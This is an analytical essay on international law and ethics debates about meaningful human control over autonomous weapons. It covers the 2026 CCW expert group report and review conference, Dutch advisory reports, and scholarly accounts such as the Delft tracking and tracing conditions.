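By July 2026 In den Bosch had turned the rolling text into a draft report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, reviewed the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control and listed four groups of practical measures. Other paragraphs covered the rest of the weapon's life cycle, including tests in realistic and variable environments. Paragraph 39(c) brought back predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC still used the earlier adjective in its commentary, describing the life-cycle requirements as essential to making human control "meaningful".

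Under paragraph 32, states could not use an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The paragraph would probably forbid an attack with the munition that searches a valley for six hours and cannot recognise a hospital, because its commander cannot know what will be beside a radar in the fourth hour. It would probably allow the same munition over uninhabited desert for twenty minutes. The tracking condition leads to the same two conclusions. But a lawyer can reach both without a theory of responsibility, because paragraph 32, as the ICRC explained, puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

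The ICRC regretted that the rolling text had dropped an earlier rule limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon finds it. The rule would reduce this risk considerably. It would not have helped the patients in the valley, because the radar beside their hospital is a military objective by nature.

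The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked. It doubted that such weapons could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, and expected them to spread to policing and armed groups.

The ICRC's notes cite the GGE's own drafts, earlier ICRC publications and a briefing by the UN human rights office. None of the notes refers to Delft. The paper shows that a detailed argument about human control could be made without citing the two philosophers, even when the wording mattered most. But it is only one paper from a group that had at least nine numbered working papers in 2025 alone, so others in the GGE may have cited them.

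### What states decided in 2026

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128 and describes the text as non-binding. The Dutch government called it a significant breakthrough. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations on. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the chair's elements, up from 42 in September 2025.

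The states agreed for the first time on how to characterize a lethal autonomous weapon system. They described it as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. Aurel Sari examined this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" for the components, meaning roughly those that the weapon needs to work. Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

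The chair said the new words conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubted this. In a network of sensors and launchers, the component that spots a target and the one that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so people may be unable to say in advance what the "system" consists of. Even components that only have the potential to feed into targeting might require a weapon review.

Sari was writing about law, but the problem would be just as serious for anyone applying the Delft account. If the system's parts change during the operation, the tracing condition requires someone who understands every combination they might form, and it is doubtful that such a person would exist.

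The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, which had to decide what to do with it. Løvold (2026), a critic of the consensus rule, followed the negotiations closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night the wording grew steadily weaker, from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither was in the text by half past three.

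States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal status open. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, though the only objections from that night that he attributes to a single country were Russia's. Both states had opposed new binding rules throughout, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said drafting would take place over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thirteen years after Article 36 asked its question, states have a term for human control that most of them can work with, but they have not agreed that a weapon without such control would be illegal.

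### The Dutch advisory report of December 2021

Citations of the Delft account are easier to find in advice to the Dutch government than in the UN expert group papers. In June 2020 the government asked the AIV and CAVV to update their 2015 report, partly to prepare for the CCW review conference of December 2021. The updated report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*, came out the same month as the conference.

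The Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner changed their minds on the main point, the need for new legislation. They had seen none in 2015, but in 2021 they advised the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, preferably in a new protocol to the CCW. They argued that such weapons cannot apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves, so using them is already unlawful and the ban would only put this in writing. "Semi-autonomous" weapons could be lawful under meaningful human control, and the advisers wanted the Netherlands both to regulate them and to invest in them.

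The advisers were not entirely clear about where the line runs between the two categories, though a great deal depends on it. They defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage specific targets without human involvement, but elsewhere described them as weapons that also "self-learn rules". The Harpy, with its programmed criteria, is fully autonomous on the first description but perhaps not on the second. In 2015 the same advisory bodies had held that a commander's decision to launch such a weapon could be enough for meaningful human control.

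The advisers had now made the absence of control part of the definition of full autonomy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguished the two, and allowed that a fully autonomous weapon might be under control. The disagreement is partly about what "fully autonomous" means. Even so, the advisers' ban does not follow from the Delft theory without further argument.

The advisers were more specific about control than in 2015. They wrote that the people who decide to use a weapon need at least a "minimum cognitive understanding" of the information involved and of the context. Control has to be present at every stage from design and procurement to deployment. The armed forces should buy only technology whose workings people can explain, and contracts with developers should include ethical conditions and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

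The advisers cited Delft work at two points. In note 115 they cited the 2018 paper to support the claim that engineers should address ethics and law in the design phase. They had used van den Hoven's Geneva presentation in 2015 to support nearly the same claim. In note 135 they cited Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum for the idea that control operates at technical, socio-technical and governance levels. The advisers used the Delft authors here as authorities on design and oversight, since neither claim depends on the tracking and tracing conditions in the Delft definition of control.

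The advisers also drew on other sources, taking their scale of autonomy from Noel Sharkey and from Amoroso and Tamburrini. They credited the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for the requirement that it be possible to trace the consequences of a weapon's use to a person or a state. This again sounds like the tracing condition, but a state can be liable for damage even if no human in the chain understood the weapon, and the Delft condition would then fail. The advisers moved further toward state liability by suggesting strict state responsibility, under which a state answers for technical failures even if it took all reasonable care. That would compensate victims, but it would not ensure that somebody was able and motivated to prevent the harm, which is what the philosophers wanted tracing to do.

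Van den Hoven was one of the four outside experts in 2015. The list of experts consulted for the second report includes nobody from Delft.

### The government's reply of 2022

In June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren adopted the advice on a ban "in full", but said that a ban would be difficult to write. They said too broad a definition would outlaw the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air-defence system, which the Netherlands relies on, while too narrow a definition would leave the ban with no practical effect. They added that the armed forces had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use.

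The ministers agreed to keep meaningful human control as a basis for regulation, and welcomed the advisers' criteria, such as the type of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the interaction between human and machine. But they declined to endorse any specific definition, saying that the degree of control must differ from situation to situation. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the Delft conditions are a single definition and still allow the required restrictions to vary with the weapon and its surroundings, as with the munition in the valley and over the desert. The diplomatic situation the ministers described was a better reason. States agreed on neither the term nor its meaning, and a government that wanted to broker a compromise had little to gain from committing itself to one definition.

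The ministers wrote that in practice the concept concerns "the role of human judgment in the deployment of weapon systems", because the law places its duties on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. They added that companies and research institutes can build human control into a weapon during development. The first statement is close to Article 36's legal argument and the second to van den Hoven's position of 2015. The ministers did not say what should happen when good design and a commander's judgement conflict.

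A note on government-funded studies of autonomous weapons and human control lists work by SIPRI (some of it with the ICRC), a dissertation by Merel Ekelhof at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and several UNIDIR studies, but nothing from Delft. The ministries also regularly consulted research institutes about meaningful human control, according to the letter, which does not name the institutes.

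## How scholars of autonomous weapons use and criticise the account

Scholars cite the 2018 paper more readily than governments do, but many of them study subjects other than weapons. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to scientists who rely on machine learning. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) uses tracing to examine whether authors understand and endorse what they produced with AI, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies both conditions to people who work with robot swarms in crisis management. The citation count is therefore poor evidence of how weapons scholars regard the paper.

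### Citing the paper and applying it

Even work on weapons may cite the Delft paper for points that have little to do with tracking or tracing. Miller (2025) cites it for the point that questions about a weapon's use depend partly on its design, and again, alongside Roff and Moyes, when he introduces the term "meaningful human control". On his own reading, control comes in degrees, and "meaningful" can mean either that control is effective or that it leads to morally correct action by a responsible person. Miller argues that an unpredictable, self-learning weapon might be acceptable under narrow conditions, such as trench warfare where civilians left long ago, but he would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop.

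Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, applies the Delft conditions. He objects that debates about "fully autonomous" weapons ignore how armed forces plan operations, and he describes control at two levels, planning and engineering. In planning, different people control different parts of the process, such as identifying targets. In engineering, designers work out whose reasons the weapon responds to and which people its actions trace back to. He requires control at both levels, in effect combining the Dutch advisers' wider loop with the Delft conditions.

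*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats the 2018 Delft paper as the standard account and turns it into a score. It criticises the literature for offering no instrument with thresholds that could compare systems and test them against a legal standard, and the Delft paper does lack one. In the score, "Understand" and "Predict" represent tracking, "Audit" represents traceability, and "Override" and "Time" represent the chance to intervene.

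This translation loses much of the Delft account, which treats a person's understanding of the weapon as part of tracing, not tracking. An audit trail can show who gave which command without showing that anyone understood the weapon or accepted responsibility for it. The translation also gives the most weight to "override", a priority that comes from Roff and Moyes and is absent from the Delft account.

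### The Comprehensive Human Oversight framework

Santoni de Sio helped extend the account to institutions. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum argued in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that accountability needs somebody with the power to demand explanations, and that existing theories of control left this out. Verdiesen developed the idea in her Delft dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). The Royal Netherlands Army supported her research, and she attended the GGE with the Dutch delegation.

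The framework is a grid of three layers and three periods. The technical layer concerns the weapon, which must accept the right inputs, keep responding to its operators' goals and norms, and produce results that people can verify. The socio-technical layer concerns the operators, who must appreciate what the weapon can do and be able to account for it afterwards. The governance layer concerns the institutions that assign roles and call people to account. Tracking belongs mainly to the technical layer and tracing to the socio-technical one, so governance is the real addition. Verdiesen filled the grid with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use:

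| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Feedback, as in some guided missiles | Battle damage assessment |

Verdiesen and colleagues found two gaps in the oversight of weapons during use. The literature offered no governance mechanism for this period. The armed forces have the targeting process, but no independent institution monitors it. Most of its steps also come before launch, so it is hard to see how the process would provide oversight of a munition that has been in the air for four hours.

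The other gap appears when the weapon is autonomous. A human sets the goal and the limits, but the weapon chooses its own actions, so nobody exercises ongoing control in the socio-technical layer. This follows almost directly from the Dutch definition the framework uses, under which nobody can stop the attack after launch. Whether this gap is also a failure of control depends on how much people can decide before launch. By 2024 Verdiesen had concluded that meaningful human control would not be enough as a requirement, partly because engineers and soldiers understand "control" as the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly.

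### What the dissertation tested

Verdiesen borrowed a monitoring method called the Glass Box to fill the gaps. People translate a value such as lawfulness into norms, and the norms into requirements that an observer can check from a system's inputs and outputs. The method treats the software itself as a black box, because manufacturers often keep it secret and the people who monitor it may lack technical training.

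Verdiesen used an expert study to find out which values matter. She invited 33 experts on autonomous systems, of whom 14 took part in two online sessions and 12 gave usable answers. In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs, and it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts ranked these options, discussed the values at stake and ranked them again:

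- The drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them.
- It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack.
- It recognises the weapons and attacks by itself.
- It also identifies three enemy fighters by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks by itself.
- It makes the same identification and asks permission to attack.
- None of these is acceptable.

The only change in the group's order after the discussion was that the two options in which the drone attacks by itself swapped places, making the one with facial recognition the more acceptable of the two. Verdiesen concluded that discussing values changes how people judge such weapons. One swap in the ranking of twelve people, with no comparison group, is weak evidence for this, and most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to.

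In both rounds, the experts ranked every option that left the attack to a human above both options in which the drone attacked by itself. This stable part of the ranking is more informative than the part that changed. The experts also disagreed about what the 99 per cent figure meant. Military participants thought it made the drone more reliable, while an expert in computer vision found it too uncertain. This disagreement is a practical problem for the tracing condition, because a commander could read an accurate specification and still misjudge the weapon.

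Verdiesen then used coloured Petri nets, a notation in which tokens move through the steps of a process, to simulate the procedures before and after a drone flight. The simulated drone is an unarmed surveillance aircraft, because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on a weapon. Before the flight, staff check the map, the weather and three rules: stay inside the area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an electronic warfare threat. Afterwards, they compare the flight path with the rules and report any breach.

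The simulation shows that an army could organise such checks without opening the software. It fills neither gap, because it assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight. It also cannot establish tracking, because a record of one flight does not show what the drone would have done in other circumstances. Verdiesen did not turn the experts' values into rules for the simulation, and she acknowledged that she had not had time to validate the framework itself.

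### Whose reasons, and what kind

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found that the "reasons" in the tracking condition could be either motivating or normative. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody notices it. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

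The 2018 paper does not specify which kind of reason a system has to track. Later authors mostly wrote about intentions and plans. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, arranged a driver's reasons on a scale from the intention to steer right to the broader aim of doing well at work. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control does. Drug addicts have strong motives for what they do, but they lack control because they cannot act on their good reasons to stop.

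Veluwenkamp's reading avoids the odd verdict about the callous commander. The patients in the hospital are a reason not to fire whether or not she cares about them, so a munition that cannot recognise hospitals fails the tracking condition in her hands just as it does in a careful commander's. She is still to blame for the attack, but her bad intentions no longer help the weapon meet the condition.

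Conflicts between people are harder. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar within 500 metres of a hospital that the commander knows is empty. The law forbids the strike if civilian harm would be excessive, and the designer has blocked all strikes that close to a hospital. If motives are what count, the weapon follows the designer's wishes over the commander's, and someone has to decide whose take priority. If normative reasons count instead, the answer depends on the facts. There are no patients to protect, so blocking the strike is a mistake, though perhaps one that a prudent designer should accept.

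If the hospital does have patients in it, competent lawyers can disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive. Veluwenkamp's reading requires the weapon to respond to the reasons that actually bear on the strike, but engineers can only build in somebody's judgement of what those reasons are. In practice they would probably use the law and the rules of engagement, so the states' disagreement about norms would arise again at the design stage.

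Miller gives a further reason for doubt, though he does not direct it at the Delft account. He argues that machines can only follow non-moral stand-ins for moral principles, such as the rule "Only shoot at weapons-carrying bipeds", limited to those in uniforms of a certain colour. He doubts that any stand-in will reliably match the moral facts. If he is right, few autonomous weapons would meet Delft's tracking condition outside very simple surroundings.

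Veluwenkamp also asked whether we can use tracking to identify who is responsible, as some of the account's supporters had assumed. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are the same for everyone. If the patients' deaths are a reason against the strike, then the commander, the programmer and the legislator all have that reason. Knowing that the weapon responds to it therefore does not show who is responsible.

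Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters could reject those moral theories, but many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but the account would then lose its support from theories of responsibility. He prefers the third response, which is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds properly to reasons and facts.

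The repair seems right, and it requires little change to the 2018 account, since the statements Veluwenkamp quotes as evidence of the assumption come from later papers on cars and lorries. But it makes tracing more important. If the programmers understand the munition and only the commander accepts responsibility, good tracking cannot make up for the lack of a person who does both. Veluwenkamp thanks both Delft philosophers for comments on a draft but does not say whether they accepted the repair.

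*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is not about weapons, takes up the normative reading and adds that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. A military example would be a munition that destroyed every radar in a valley but wrecked the ceasefire its commander was trying to protect.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control

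Amoroso and Tamburrini start from legal and ethical duties that require humans to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, remain in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and take the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They cite the Delft paper in a note for its emphasis on tracking, but they set aside the moral responsibility gap, the Delft paper's starting point, to concentrate on criminal law.

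They reject any single standard for all weapons, including the Dutch wider loop. Planning may secure control over targets that commanders have already located, they argue, but it does little for targets that turn up during the mission. They propose "if-then" rules that link the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities to one of five levels:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
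2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make levels 1 and 2 the default and require international agreement for any exception. Level 3 might be enough for targets chosen in advance, where the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed. Level 4 might be enough for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as incoming shells. They rule out level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a human still makes the targeting decision.

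They apply this strictly. The British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. They would not make an exception for it, even though it cannot loiter and the operator must therefore already believe that the box contains targets. They note that an earlier version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let humans select the targets. By the same reasoning, the munition that searches an empty desert for twenty minutes would probably need a human to choose or approve each radar, although it can meet the tracking condition without one.

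*Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), a set of slides, instead defends general criteria that apply to any weapon. One advantage is that the ethics of autonomous weapons stays continuous with the ethics of other weapons. The Delft conditions are general in this way. Levels of human control are easier to verify, but a level alone does not show whether the person who approves a target knows anything about it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require design and training that give operators information they can understand, including why the machine proposed a target.

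*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects that it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy a demand for control, and proposes the term "command" instead. The five levels do limit systems in this way, but the objection is weaker against the Delft conditions, which do not rule out high autonomy.

Verdiesen, replying from Delft, objects that Amoroso and Tamburrini, like Umbrello, deal only with the interaction between human and machine and disregard governance. This is partly unfair, because Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to notify one another of proposed exceptions and to agree on verification procedures, which are both forms of governance. However, neither their proposal nor Verdiesen's simulation provides for independent oversight while a weapon is in use.

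### Working from the law of war

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) divides control into parts that fit the way commanders prepare an attack. Awareness of the weapon and the surroundings informs both the choice of a suitable weapon and settings ("weaponeering") and the limits on the context of its use. Awareness and these limits together let a commander predict the weapon's effects, and all of this supports accountability.

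Its section on awareness cites the Delft paper for one danger, that a controller "insufficiently appreciates" what the system can do. This danger corresponds to the first half of the tracing condition. None of the parts corresponds to the tracking condition, since a commander can predict with complete confidence that a crude munition will strike the radar beside the hospital. The law then forbids the launch, so the moral reasons affect the commander's decision and need not affect the machine.

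The approaches would give commanders and weapon reviewers different things to check:

| Approach | A commander before launch | A weapon reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Delft, with Veluwenkamp's repair | Do I understand this weapon, and do I accept that I will answer for what it does? | Does the weapon respond to hospitals and similar facts across varied tests? |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Does an agreed exception cover this use? If not, who will choose each target? | Does the design allow the required level of control, with information operators can understand? |
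| *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* | Do I know enough about the weapon and the area to predict the effects? | Can trained users predict the weapon's behaviour and limit the context of its use? |

A reviewer usually examines a weapon before any commander has a mission for it, so the reviewer can check the design and the training but not what a particular commander will understand during a mission. Review standards also vary. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the US directive on autonomy in weapons comes close to their model, but senior officials can override the directive's policy, so a weapon that fails a review today could pass a later one. Verdiesen recommends an international standard for weapon reviews, with review committees using the findings from each deployment to set requirements for the next. States would still have to choose what reviewers should test for.
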